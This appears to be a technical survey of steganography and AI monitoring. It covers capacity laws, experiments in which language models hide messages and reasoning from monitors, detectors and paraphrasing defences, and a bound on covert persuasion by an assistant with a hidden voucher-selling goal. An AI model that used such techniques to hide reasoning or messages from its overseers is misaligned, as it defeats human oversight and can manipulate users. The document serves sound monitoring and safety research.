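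This result needs stronger assumptions than Zamir's. The main one is that *learning parity with noise* is hard. In this problem, someone receives many equations about sums of secret bits, each sum being recorded only as odd or even, and a fraction of the answers are wrong. The assumption is that the list of answers looks random. Christ and Gunn's guarantee holds if either of two conditions is true:

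- The problem resists even attackers whose running time grows exponentially with the square root of its size.
- It resists all polynomial-time attackers, and so does the *planted XOR* problem, which asks whether otherwise random data contain a small set of positions whose bits always add up to an even number.

Assumptions like these can turn out to be wrong. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that an earlier version of Christ and Gunn's work used the planted XOR assumption with too many samples for it to hold. Christ and Gunn reduced the number and kept all their results. An efficient attack on the repaired assumption would remove one of the two grounds for the guarantee, and could give monitors a working test. A theorem about all possible monitors, like the one on couplings, does not carry this risk.

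A monitor who cannot detect a message may still be able to destroy it. Hopper and colleagues had to limit what an interfering warden may do, because a warden who could replace every text with a fresh sample would destroy any hidden message. Zamir likewise expects a complete rephrasing to remove the hidden message. Rewriting every reply this way would protect against hidden messages but would not reveal who had been sending them.

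### What the results assume

All of these guarantees rest on three premises about the sender, the receiver and the message.

*The sender can sample the cover distribution.* Hopper and colleagues assume a perfect source that supplies independent samples on request and can go back to an earlier point and continue differently. They call this assumption the weakest point of all their constructions. If the source is a person, the samples may not be independent, and a real warden would exploit this. A language model fits the assumption much better, because the software has the exact probabilities of the next word and can sample from them as often as needed.

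With some schemes, the sender needs to know less about the cover text. If the cover consists of independent items from one source, such as photographs, then photograph A followed by B is exactly as likely as B followed by A, so the sender can hide a bit in the order without knowing either probability. Ryabko and Ryabko built a perfectly secure scheme on this idea in *Provably Secure Universal Steganographic Systems*. The scheme doesn't work for the words of a sentence, which are not independent. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) extends it to sources in which each item depends on a limited number of earlier ones, and the sender needs to know only that number. The paper also shows that some assumption about the source is unavoidable.

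A monitor can detect the sender if the sender's estimate of the cover distribution is wrong. Suppose role-compliant agents actually write "Hello" 75% of the time, while the sender follows the table above and writes it 70% of the time. The relative entropy is only 0.006 nats per greeting, but after 1,000 greetings a monitor who knows the true rate can tell the two apart with an average error of about 4%.

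*The sender and receiver share a key that the monitor lacks.* If the receiver had no secret, the monitor could read the message the same way the receiver does. Public-key schemes relax this premise by letting the receiver publish one key for hiding messages and keep another for recovering them, so the two parties don't have to agree on a secret in advance. Hopper and colleagues noted that one of their constructions becomes such a scheme if the sender uses public-key encryption whose output looks random. Backes and Cachin, in *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks*, defined security against a monitor who also interferes with the communication, and Christ and Gunn give public-key versions of their codes. In all of these schemes the receiver still has a secret that the monitor lacks, but the airline's customer has none, which is one reason to doubt that the guarantees apply to persuasion.

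*The hidden message looks random.* In the greeting example, the table works because 0 and 1 are equally likely. If 80% of the hidden bits were 0, the sender would write "Hello" in 80% + 20% × 0.4 = 88% of replies instead of 70%, and the monitor could detect the scheme by counting greetings.

Encrypting the message before hiding it makes its bits look random. Ryabko and Ryabko point out that the bits are exactly random only with an ideal cipher, and that the output of ordinary ciphers just looks random to anyone with limited computing power. A sender who uses a perfect coupling but encrypts with a short key therefore has only computational security.

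## How much information a text can hide

The *steganographic capacity* of a text is the most hidden information it can carry at a given level of detectability. Two laws describe how it grows. If the sender reproduces the distribution of cover text exactly, capacity grows in proportion to the length of the text. If the sender disturbs that distribution, even slightly, capacity grows only with the square root of the length, so a text four times as long hides only twice as much. (The greeting and token calculations below are illustrations and come from no source.)

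### A sender who reproduces the distribution

The upper limit on hidden information is the *entropy* of the text, the average number of bits needed to record which text the source produced. The receiver works out the message from the text, so the message can't contain more information than the text does. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A greeting that is "Hello" 70% of the time and "Hi" 30% of the time has an entropy of 0.88 bits.

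The coupling for greetings shown earlier conveys only 0.40 bits per greeting, well short of that. A sender can do better by encoding the message in many greetings at once. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* does this by extending the trick of hiding a bit in the order of two photographs. Ten independent greetings, seven of which are "Hello", can appear in 120 equally probable orders, and the sender picks the order whose number encodes the message. The order can carry up to 6.9 bits, or 0.69 per greeting. With 100 greetings, 70 of them "Hello", the capacity is 0.85 bits per greeting, and it approaches 0.88 as the number of greetings grows.

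Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, proved that capacity equals entropy if the cover consists of independent items and the monitor reads the text without changing it. They also studied a sender who must start from a given text and may change only part of it. Suppose each *token* (a word or piece of a word) is equally likely to be one of two words, and the sender may change 11% of the tokens. The capacity is then half a bit per token, however long the text is. The monitor can't detect changes as long as the altered texts have the same distribution as the originals. They do here, just as a series of coin tosses still looks like a series of coin tosses after someone turns over some of the coins.

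Hiding a lot of information undetectably in human writing is hard. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* shows that for some very complicated sources, any scheme that hides a fixed number of bits per character needs a description that grows exponentially with the length of the text. Human writing is probably such a source. Two people can agree in advance that one prewritten text means "yes" and another means "no", but each further bit doubles the number of texts they have to prepare, and a monitor who reads enough of their correspondence will notice that they keep reusing the same few texts.

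### A sender who disturbs the distribution

The square-root law comes from research on images, where the sender usually alters a photograph without knowing the statistical distribution of photographs. Filler, Ker and Fridrich, in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009), thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build a perfectly secure scheme for covers as complex as digital media. It is therefore more useful to ask how much a sender can hide before a monitor can reliably detect it.

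The law follows from a short calculation. Suppose the sender moves the probability of each symbol x from P₀(x) to P₀(x) + δa(x), where δ is the size of the disturbance and a(x) its direction. The values of a(x) add up to zero, because the new probabilities must still add up to 1. The relative entropy for one symbol is

D = −Σ P₀(x) ln[1 + δa(x)/P₀(x)].

For small u, ln(1 + u) is approximately u − u²/2. The first term contributes δΣa(x), which is zero. Only the squared term remains:

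D ≈ cδ², where c = ½ Σ a(x)²/P₀(x).

Relative entropy adds up over independent symbols, so n of them cost ncδ². A sender with a total budget of ε therefore needs δ ≤ √(ε/(cn)). The disturbance is proportional to the share of symbols that carry the message, so the number of such symbols is proportional to

nδ ≤ √(εn/c).

Each symbol's contribution to detectability grows with the square of the disturbance δ, so halving δ cuts that contribution to a quarter. The sender therefore benefits from spreading a message thinly over a long text. But if the sender doubles both the message and the text, δ stays the same and the total detectability doubles. *Locally Square Distortion and Batch Steganographic Capacity* describes the same relationship for images, where detectability grows with the square of the number of changes.

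*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) sets out a theorem for a cover of n independent bits, each affected with the same probability by a hidden message of size m. If m grows faster than √n, a monitor can detect the message as accurately as desired by counting the ones, provided n is large enough. If m grows more slowly, no detector does much better than guessing when n is large.

Between the two, when m stays proportional to √n, the constant c sets how well the monitor can do. (Twice c is the *Fisher information*, a standard measure of how visible a small change is.) Filler, Ker and Fridrich extended the theorem to covers in which each symbol depends on the one before it. Ker, Pevný and colleagues tested the law on three real embedding methods in *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), and Ker reports that detectors of the time performed as the law predicts.

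How much a particular image can hide depends on its content as well as its size. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) points out that a uniform image is much less secure than a richly textured one. Similarly, a fixed legal disclaimer can hide less than a free-form essay of the same length.

Under the law, the total amount of hidden information can grow without limit, but the amount per symbol shrinks towards zero. Measuring security per symbol can therefore mislead. Cachin counted a scheme as perfectly secure for long sequences if the relative entropy divided by the length tends to zero. Wang and Moulin object that the undivided total can still grow without limit, in which case the monitor's error tends to zero. For example, a sender whose message grows with n^¾ satisfies Cachin's condition, but a monitor will eventually detect it.

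### Radio signals and the extra logarithm

The same law holds for a radio sender who hides a faint signal in background noise. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* that such a sender can transmit a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of the channel without a monitor detecting the signal. If the sender tries to transmit more, either the monitor detects the signal or the receiver can't read it. The sender and receiver need a shared secret, and the sender needs to know a minimum level for the monitor's noise.

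An image can hide somewhat more than a radio signal, on the order of √n × log n bits. Bash and colleagues attribute the logarithm to the receiver of an image seeing every symbol without noise, which lets the choice of which symbol to change carry information too. For example, three tokens that are each 0 or 1 can hide two bits, the first recording whether the first two tokens differ and the second whether the last two differ. Changing at most one token can produce any of the four possible messages. With 15 tokens, changing at most one can encode four bits. The logarithm grows so slowly that long texts still hide far less than the linear law would allow.

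### A 300-token reply

Suppose, for simplicity, that an assistant writes a 300-token reply in which each token is equally likely to be one of two words. The reply then has one bit of entropy per token. A sender who reproduces this distribution exactly can hide up to 300 bits in the reply, and up to 1,200 bits in a text four times as long.

A second sender starts from an innocent reply and overwrites some of its tokens with the hidden message. The replacements aren't quite natural, because they come out as B 60% of the time instead of 50%. The sender and receiver use their key to pick which tokens to overwrite, and each token has the same chance of being picked. If the sender overwrites m of the n tokens on average, a monitor without the key sees B with probability 0.5 + 0.1m/n at every position. The disturbance δ is therefore 0.1m/n. For two equally likely words, the relative entropy of one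 token is about 2δ², so the whole text costs

n × 2 × (0.1m/n)² = 0.02m²/n.

A budget of 0.02 nats keeps any monitor's average error at 45% or more and limits m to at most √n. Each overwritten token carries 0.97 bits, slightly less than one bit because the two words are no longer equally likely.

| Text | Tokens | Hidden bits, exact distribution | Hidden bits, disturbed distribution | Share of tokens overwritten |
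|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 300 | 300 | 17 | 5.8% |
| Four times as long | 1,200 | 1,200 | 34 | 2.9% |
| 100 replies | 30,000 | 30,000 | 168 | 0.6% |

The last row assumes a monitor who pools the replies. The second sender must then hide fewer than two bits per reply. If it kept hiding 17 bits in each, it would be about as easy to detect after 100 replies as the earlier assistant that recommended the voucher in 60% of conversations instead of 50%.

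Cutting the budget to a quarter halves the second sender's capacity. The first sender uses none of the budget, so tightening it does not affect that sender's capacity.

The second sender depends heavily on the key. If the monitor knew which tokens to look at, each overwritten token would use up 0.02 nats on its own, and the budget would allow only one, however long the text. Picking 17 positions out of 300 at random takes about 91 bits of key, several times the length of the message. Ker notes this problem and considers senders who pick from a shorter list of position sets. Even then, the key's length must grow at least in proportion to the message's for the square-root law to hold.

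### The condition that separates the two laws

*Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) shows how to determine which law applies to a noisy channel with a finite set of symbols. One symbol means "off", and the transmitter sends it whenever it has no message. Noise turns each symbol into a distribution of outputs. Which law applies depends on whether some mixture of the other symbols' output distributions is identical to the output distribution of "off".

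If the sender can mix the other symbols in proportions that produce the same output distribution as silence, capacity grows in proportion to the length n. If no such mixture exists, capacity grows with √n. To send a fixed number of bits per symbol, the sender would then have to transmit for a fixed share of the time. The average output would differ from silence by a fixed amount, and the total relative entropy would grow without limit as n increased.

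In one example, the receiver's output is a fair coin toss when the transmitter is off. The transmitter can also send +1 or −1, and each arrives correctly with the same probability. If it sends them equally often, the output is still a fair coin toss, so hiding the transmission does not reduce capacity. In another example, "off" is a 0, the only other symbol is a 1, and noise flips each with a small probability. Sending 1s makes 1s more common in the output, and no mixture of symbols can correct for that, so the square-root law applies.

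The greetings example illustrates this condition. Suppose that role-compliant agents write "Hello" 70% of the time, and the sender's only signal is to write it 90% of the time. Any use of the signal raises the average, so the square-root law applies. A second signal, writing "Hello" 40% of the time, lets the sender cancel out that increase. If it uses the first signal for 60% of greetings and the second for 40%, the average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7, the same as the baseline. The sender can then hide about 0.21 bits in every greeting indefinitely. The coupling shown earlier is a mixture of this kind, with "always Hello" as one signal and "Hello two times in five" as the other. An assistant that only ever pushes towards the voucher can't balance its signals this way, because they are all on the same side of the baseline.

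Wang and colleagues caution that steganography needs its own analysis, because an image steganographer sees the cover before choosing what to do, while a radio sender can't see the noise in advance. The comparison with radio is closer when the sender generates the text itself. A radio is silent when it has nothing to send, but an assistant produces varied text even when it has nothing to hide. If the sender can write any token, this ordinary text is always a mixture of its possible signals. For example, writing "Hello" 70% of the time and "Hi" 30% of the time is a mixture of "always Hello" and "always Hi". The sender can therefore fail to match ordinary text only by getting the proportions wrong.

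*Reliable Deniable Communication* (Che, Bakshi and Jaggi, 2013) compares the linear and square-root results and concludes that they differ mainly in what counts as a realistic scheme. The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what the sender can do.

### How the monitor's knowledge changes capacity

A monitor often knows more than the raw text or signal. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, July 2026) examines how much this extra knowledge helps. In the paper's model, a sender adds a faint hidden signal to ordinary public radio traffic. The monitor knows everything it could physically learn about that traffic, such as its timing and protocol. It subtracts its best estimate of the public part and tests what is left.

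The square-root law survives, and only its constant changes. The sender can transmit about

(σ₀² / (σ_B² ln 2)) × √(εn) bits,

where σ_B² is the variance of the receiver's noise and σ₀² the variance of what remains after the monitor's subtraction. This remainder consists of the monitor's own noise and its error in predicting the public traffic. In one of their numerical examples the two parts have equal variance, so the sender can hide twice as much as it could from a monitor who predicted the traffic perfectly. Better predictions can remove that advantage, but they can't push capacity below the limit that the monitor's own noise sets. A sender also can't beat the formula by staying silent most of the time and transmitting in short bursts. If the remainder varies over time, the sender does best to concentrate its signal where the monitor predicts worst. Where the leftover variance is twice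 as large, the best power is four times as large.

The theorem requires the remainder to follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution whose variance the monitor knows. Words don't follow such a distribution, so the theorem is only an analogy for text. It suggests that an imperfect sender can hide less information when the monitor can predict most of a reply, but that the amount still grows in the same way.

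Uncertainty about the baseline can change how capacity grows with n. Che and colleagues studied a case in which everyone knows only a range for the level of noise. The monitor can then mistake a steady signal for a slightly noisier channel, and capacity grows in proportion to n, provided that the ranges for the receiver and the monitor meet certain conditions. The same could happen with greetings. If role-compliant agents write "Hello" anywhere between 65% and 75% of the time and the monitor can't narrow this down, a sender with a true baseline of 70% can shift it to 72% indefinitely without being exposed by more data.

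How much a text can hide depends on the monitor's test as well as on what the monitor knows. In *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, Harmsen and Pearlman (2008) treat capacity as depending on the detector as much as on the channel. In one of their examples, a detector flags a string of bits if more than half are ones. At least half of all strings pass, so a sender who knows the rule loses at most one bit of capacity. If a 300-token reply could otherwise hide one bit per token, it would still hide 299 bits. They also note that real detectors typically check each image in a series of emails separately. A sender can then hide a fixed amount in every email, because the detector never combines the weak evidence from each.

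In *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*, El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap for images. They calculated that the amount an image can hide from the best possible detector is very small compared with what published methods hide. They suggest that nobody may yet have built the best possible detector for those methods. A sender can therefore exceed the theoretical limit for years without being caught, but a better detector could still catch it, and a monitor can run that detector on old texts.

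### Which law fits a language model

Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, gives the rule of thumb that capacity grows with the square root of the cover's size for imperfect schemes and linearly for perfect ones. Ker draws on a distinction between artificial covers, which are mathematical objects, and empirical covers, which come from the world. Photographs are empirical covers, and nobody can write down their distribution. A language model's own output is an artificial cover with known probabilities, which makes perfect or nearly perfect schemes much more realistic than they were for photographs.

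The linear law therefore fits a sender who controls the sampling, the step where the software picks a token from those probabilities. The schemes of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues and of Zamir work at this step. The theorem about very complicated sources doesn't rule this out, because the model is itself a program that describes the distribution. With a short key, the protection holds only against monitors with limited computing power. Capacity still depends on entropy, so a 300-token reply with half a bit of entropy per token would hide at most 150 bits. A monitor can reduce this capacity by checking the sampling, but not by reading the text alone.

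The square-root law applies to a model that has learned to hide information in its word choices and only approximates its normal writing. Training or a system prompt can change the probabilities of its words but usually doesn't give it control over the random numbers used to select them. To match its normal writing exactly, its choices would have to average out to the right proportions in every context, and small errors are likely to remain.

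This match between laws and models is an inference from the conditions of the theorems, which cover images, radio and abstract sources. It may also overstate how much an imperfect model can hide, because the law applies to a sender who disturbs each token less as the total amount of text grows. A deployed model doesn't know how many of its replies a monitor will collect, and its errors don't shrink as the number of replies grows, so a monitor who knows the baseline will eventually detect that it is hiding something.

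## What language models have hidden in tests

In theory, a sender who controls the sampling can hide as many bits in a reply as the reply has entropy. For real replies this is a lot. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured an average entropy of 783 bits in a Llama 2 model's answers to everyday instructions. The answers averaged 1,274 bytes, so the theoretical capacity is about 600 bits per kilobyte. (This conversion, the bounds on TV and the 30-bit example below are illustrations and come from no source.)

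Experimenters have tested three ways of using this capacity. They can have an outside program pick the model's words, prompt the model to hide something in its own writing, or train it to do so. Only the outside programs come close to the theoretical limit. Models that were prompted or trained to hide information managed short phrases or a few numbers per reply.

### Programs that pick the words

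*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares six provably secure methods for language models. Four leave the model's distribution unchanged at every step, so the relative entropy is zero. One of these four, based on range coding, uses nearly all of the available entropy.

The remaining problems are mostly practical. The receiver has to split the plain text into tokens again, and a split that differs from the sender's can garble the message. According to Yan and colleagues, no method yet leaves the distribution unchanged, guarantees correct decoding and needs little computation.

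Rounding can also expose a sender. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cao, Wang and Hu that found statistical traces in programs built on theoretically secure methods. The theorems behind these methods assume exact probabilities, but computers store them with limited precision.

A model with access to tools may be able to write the steganography program itself. In *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) report that coding agents built working steganographic systems, and that the main obstacle was getting two agents to choose the same one without prior agreement. Tests of what a model can hide in its own writing therefore don't show the most that an agent with tools can hide.

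### Models prompted to hide a message

Zolkowski and colleagues tested frontier models in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025). According to *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026), the models could pass hidden messages, but the most hidden reasoning they managed was tracking one binary variable through a few updates.

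Tailor and colleagues reused the 2025 prompts and list of phrases with newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote 2,400 replies to ordinary requests. In each reply, the model had to hide a phrase of at most 20 characters using one of six encoding rules. The same model then received the request, the reply and the rule, and tried to recover the phrase. Gemini succeeded in 89% of cases, Claude in 59% and GPT in 53%.

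These rates measure how often the phrase got through, not how well it was hidden. Some rules convert the phrase into a computer code, such as a string of hexadecimal digits, and some replies simply contained that string. A decoder can read it easily, but a monitor would notice it too.

A failed recovery also doesn't show whether the encoder or the decoder failed. To tell which, Tailor and colleagues wrote a program that searches each reply for the phrase without using the decoder's answer. It found the phrase in 168 replies where the decoder had missed it. In 706 replies, including 58 of those 168, the program could reconstruct the phrase only from patterns in word lengths or first letters that the rules had not asked for. Gemini wrote 675 of the 706. To check for coincidences, they searched 1,500 replies for unrelated phrases and found none.

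When Tailor and colleagues added the extra patterns to the search, the ranking of the models reversed. The share of Gemini's replies in which the program could find the phrase rose from 42.8%, the lowest of the three models, to 71.0%, the highest. A monitor that searches for known patterns would also miss phrases hidden in other patterns, and it would have to search without being given the phrase. Even the expanded search leaves 946 successful recoveries unexplained.

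A decoder may guess some of the text it "recovers". Tailor and colleagues edited 58 replies to change one letter of the hidden phrase, for example turning "media molds us" into "meeia molds us". Gemini returned the original phrase in 44 cases and the edited one in only 4. When they replaced the whole phrase, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. Gemini probably reads most of the letters and corrects the rest into plausible English, so the recovery rate overstates how reliably each letter gets through. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) uses the steganographic gap instead of exact recovery. This gap is how much more useful a text is to a reader who can decode it than to an equally able reader who cannot.

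Schulz and colleagues had eight models hide a sequence of ten values in the opening of a reply, and used GPT-5-mini as a monitor to rate how suspicious each opening looked on a scale from 1 to 10. Several combinations of model and encoding method were accurate and scored 3 or less, which the researchers count as covert.

This is a weaker standard than Cachin's. GPT-5-mini judged one text at a time and had no baseline to compare it with. Most of the methods hid values in formatting, so a monitor who knew how often the model normally uses that formatting might detect them by counting.

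### Hiding reasoning is harder than hiding a message

To hide a message, a model only has to encode information it already has, but to hide its reasoning, it has to use the disguised text as working memory, reading back an earlier result, calculating the next one and hiding that too. An assistant might need this ability to plan in writing without a monitor detecting the plan.

Schulz and colleagues tested it by asking models to calculate the ten values instead of copying them from the prompt. Essentially no combination of model and method was both accurate and covert. The models got the first few values right but did no better than chance on the rest. They had probably worked out the early values internally and then copied them into the text.

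Training helped, but much less than it did with messages. Within about a hundred steps of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could almost perfectly hide values it was given. When it had to calculate the values itself, it reached only 69% accuracy after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing.

Schulz and colleagues also fine-tuned six models on correctly worked examples, so the models did not have to discover the technique themselves. The models took 300 to 2,100 steps to learn to hide given values. They learned hidden reasoning in 6 of 11 combinations of model and task, where it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps. In the other five, they had not learned it when training stopped, usually after about ten times as many steps as they had needed for given values.

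In the one clear exception, GPT-5.5 learned from a prompt alone to do a hidden calculation while solving a packing puzzle, which eight other models failed to do. In this puzzle, the model tries several selections of items before it settles on the best, and nothing dictates which selections it tries. GPT-5.5 used those choices to work through the hidden calculation. It got the calculation right in 92% of cases, compared with 46% when it had to answer without any written steps.

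With reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mastered nine hidden steps of the same puzzle within about twenty training steps. A much larger Qwen model managed this even though its reward depended only on the final answer. Schulz and colleagues suggest that hidden reasoning is easier when the choices carrying it don't affect the visible task, and they advise monitors to watch such choices in agents' transcripts.

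To check whether the successful models used their disguised text, Schulz and colleagues changed one hidden value partway through. After the first three or four positions, no model returned to the correct sequence. Most carried the error forward, and the others lost track. This is good evidence that the models were reading the text, although altered text may also confuse a model.

Because the models were explicitly told or trained to hide information, these results are closer to an upper limit on ability than to a forecast of what models will do unprompted. But models might be able to do more than the results show, since Schulz and colleagues tested frontier models only with prompts, and an encoding method they didn't think of might be easier to learn.

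Models can learn a very simple form of hidden reasoning with little training. Roger and Greenblatt fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to agree with a user's politics, which it had to infer from the user's birth year and opinion of a past president. It learned to open its answer with one of 18 innocuous sentences, each standing for an election year, and then used that sentence to choose its answer. It agreed with the user 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly. Training took only 2,000 examples, but two of the six runs failed, and the model only had to encode one of 18 years.

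### Detectors

Research on detectors has fallen behind. Yan and colleagues count 148 ways of hiding messages in text and 60 detectors, only five of which can use large language models. Most of the detectors are tested on old data, with 46 of the 60 using a set of tweets published in 2009 and 43 using film reviews published in 2011.

The usual test is also easier than the task a monitor faces. The innocent examples are human-written sentences from the dataset, while a language model generates the texts with hidden messages. A detector can therefore score well just by recognising machine-written text. A monitor of an AI assistant has to compare the assistant's replies with other replies from the same model. Dimgba and Williams (2026) point out in *StegoGuard-LM* that a detector's success at telling human from machine text does not show that it can do this.

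Dimgba and Williams generated replies with two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and hid messages in copies of those replies through three channels. One channel constrained the choice of tokens and carried one bit per token. Another swapped synonyms and carried one to four bits per reply. The third inserted invisible characters and served mainly as a control. All three channels worked for 104 replies, and the receiver could decode every message before any defence was applied.

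The detector combined 17 measurements, such as the probability two other language models assigned to the text, with a scan for invisible characters. In comparisons with clean replies, its AUROC was 98.6% for the token-choice channel and 72.5% for the synonym channel. The bound given earlier implies that, apart from sampling error, the total variation distance (TV) from clean replies is at least about 0.83 for token choices and 0.26 for synonyms. Neither channel preserved the model's distribution; if one had, every detector's AUROC against it would be 50%.

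### Detecting a channel does not always stop the message

Dimgba and Williams then tested whether a defence based on the detector would keep messages from reaching the receiver. A small language model, Gemma 2 2B, paraphrased replies, and a filter removed invisible characters. They tried this on every reply, and then only on replies that the detector flagged at a sensitive or a strict threshold. The strict threshold aimed for a 1% false-alarm rate.

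| | AUROC | Every reply | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-choice messages stopped | 98.6% | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 51 of 104 |
| Synonym messages stopped | 72.5% | 103 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 1 of 104 |
| Invisible-character messages stopped | 100% | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Clean replies altered | – | 104 of 104 | 35 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

Rewriting stopped nearly every synonym message when it was applied to all replies, but just one when it was applied only to replies that the strict detector flagged. The rewriter worked equally well in both cases, but the detector didn't flag the other 103 replies, so they were never rewritten.

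The AUROC of 72.5% overstates how useful the detector is when hidden messages are rare, because it averages over all false-alarm rates. In that case a monitor can tolerate only a few false alarms, and at those low rates the detector caught almost nothing. The sensitive threshold caught more, but using it meant altering a third of the replies that had no hidden message.

A message counts as stopped here if the receiver could not recover all of it, so part of it could still get through. This doesn't seem to have happened much with messages hidden in token choices. After Gemma rewrote all the replies, the decoder still returned 946 bits, but 49.6% were correct, about what guessing would give.

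### Paraphrasing as a defence

Paraphrasing every reply can remove a hidden message without anyone having to detect it, provided the message depends on the wording and the paraphraser changes the wording while keeping the meaning. Roger and Greenblatt tested how much hidden information survives paraphrasing.

The researchers wrote the encoding and decoding programs themselves, rather than relying on models to invent good ways of hiding messages, and let the programs call language models, including GPT-4. If these programs hide messages at least as well as a model could, the amount of hidden information that survives paraphrasing is an upper limit on what the model could get through. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase because the paraphraser has to be a model that isn't expected to recognise the code and preserve it.

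Some methods hid many bits per answer without a visible loss of quality before paraphrasing, but almost all hid less than 2 bits per answer afterwards. That is roughly 3 bits per kilobyte, about a two-hundredth of the theoretical capacity of the Llama 2 answers. The best results also needed a paraphraser that saw the question and kept only what was relevant to it, and a penalty for answers that looked abnormal.

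The average can conceal rare successes. Roger and Greenblatt estimated capacity from how often the decoder recovered the entire message, and treated every other attempt as a total loss. If a message has n bits and the decoder recovers it with frequency f, the estimate is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)].

If a 30-bit message gets through one time in twenty, C is about 1.2 bits. That would count as nearly harmless, but a sender who can keep trying would eventually deliver all 30 bits.

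Paraphrasing also lowered the quality scores of answers to everyday instructions by 8%, although it did little damage to explanations of maths problems. And a weak paraphraser can't replace every choice that may carry information. It may fail to find an alternative to the example an answer uses, or fail to determine whether two lines of computer code can be safely swapped.

Later work supports this concern about choices of content. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) found that messages encoded in the kind of reasoning step a model writes survive ordinary paraphrasing better than messages encoded in keywords. However, paraphrasing that specifically removes the kind of step carrying the message blocks much of the communication.

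### Paraphrasing and retraining

Paraphrasing can also test whether a model already hides reasoning in its *scratchpad*, the working it writes before an answer. The obvious method is to paraphrase the scratchpad as the model writes it and see whether its answers get worse, but the interruption itself can make them worse. In an informal trial at Anthropic, merely dividing the scratchpad into chunks lowered performance.

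*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment that used retraining to get around this. The experimenters collected 10,000 scratchpads in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved maths problems correctly, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. They then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the original wording had contained hidden steps that helped with the maths, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse. The two copies had very similar scores on 1,500 samples from a standard maths test.

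The author names several reasons for caution.

- *The paraphrases may preserve the code.* If the paraphraser always turns numbered lists into bulleted ones, a model can learn the same code with bullets. Paraphrasing only breaks the code if it makes the wording uniform or random.
- *A drop would be ambiguous too.* Paraphrased scratchpads may simply be harder to learn from. Scratchpads that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had paraphrased in separate chunks were less consistent in style, and gave slightly worse results.
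- *Reasoning hidden in the meaning would survive.* The author guesses that current models do little of this, but the experiment can't show it.

To allow for an imperfect paraphraser, the author assumes that it broke at least a fifth of any link between wording and hidden content. On that assumption, hidden reasoning contributes at most five times the measured gap, or about 7 percentage points. Writing out the reasoning improves accuracy by more than 50 points, so visible reasoning would still account for most of the benefit. The author acknowledges that this argument is rough, and a measured gap of 5 points in a future model would be much more worrying.

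The experiment tested one early version of one model on maths problems, with plenty of room to write. It can detect hidden reasoning only if that reasoning raises the test score. If a model hid a plan for selling vouchers in its scratchpad, removing the plan would not lower its maths score.

### Recovery and influence

In all of these tests, the receiver knows how to read the code. Tailor and colleagues gave their decoders the rule, Dimgba and Williams gave theirs the channel's settings, and a model that reasons in disguised text has to read its own code. But the visible advice influences the airline's customer, who doesn't decode anything, and none of these experiments measured whether a reader made a different decision. An assistant could talk customers into taking the voucher without hiding any message. Paraphrasing wouldn't prevent this, because a faithful paraphrase would still advise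 the customer to take the voucher.

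## Persuasion differs from a secret message

Hidden messages depend on a secret key, but the airline's customer has none and reads the same words as the monitor. This puts a limit on persuasion: an assistant can't change what users choose, on average, by more than it changes their conversations. (The derivations and worked numbers below come from no source, except where the text names one.)

### A bound on influence

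The argument has three premises.

1. *The monitor sees the whole conversation*, including any earlier sessions that still affect the user.
2. *The assistant affects the user only through the conversation.* After the same conversation, the same user is equally likely to take the voucher whichever assistant wrote the replies.
3. *The assistant knows about the user only what the conversation reveals.* It has no customer file that the monitor can't see.

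Let u(c) be the share of users who take the voucher after conversation c. Under these premises, u(c) is the same for both assistants. The hidden goal therefore changes the overall share of users who take the voucher by

Σ [P₁(c) − P₀(c)] u(c) ≤ TV.

Because u(c) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when users take the voucher after every conversation that the hidden goal makes more probable, and after no others. The sum then equals the total variation distance (TV) between the two assistants' distributions of conversations. This limit is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, which says that processing two distributions in the same way cannot increase the distance between them.

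In the airline example, the hidden goal raises voucher recommendations from 20% to 60%, which gives a TV of 0.4. Suppose 70% of customers take the voucher if the assistant recommends it, and 10% do if it recommends the refund. Uptake then rises from 22% to 46%, a shift of 24 percentage points. The shift could reach the limit of 40 points only if every customer followed the recommendation.

If TV is zero, a persuader causes no shift on average. A customer may still take the voucher because of a badly worded reply, but a role-compliant agent would have produced that reply just as often. A steganographer, by contrast, can still deliver as many bits as the text has entropy when TV is zero.

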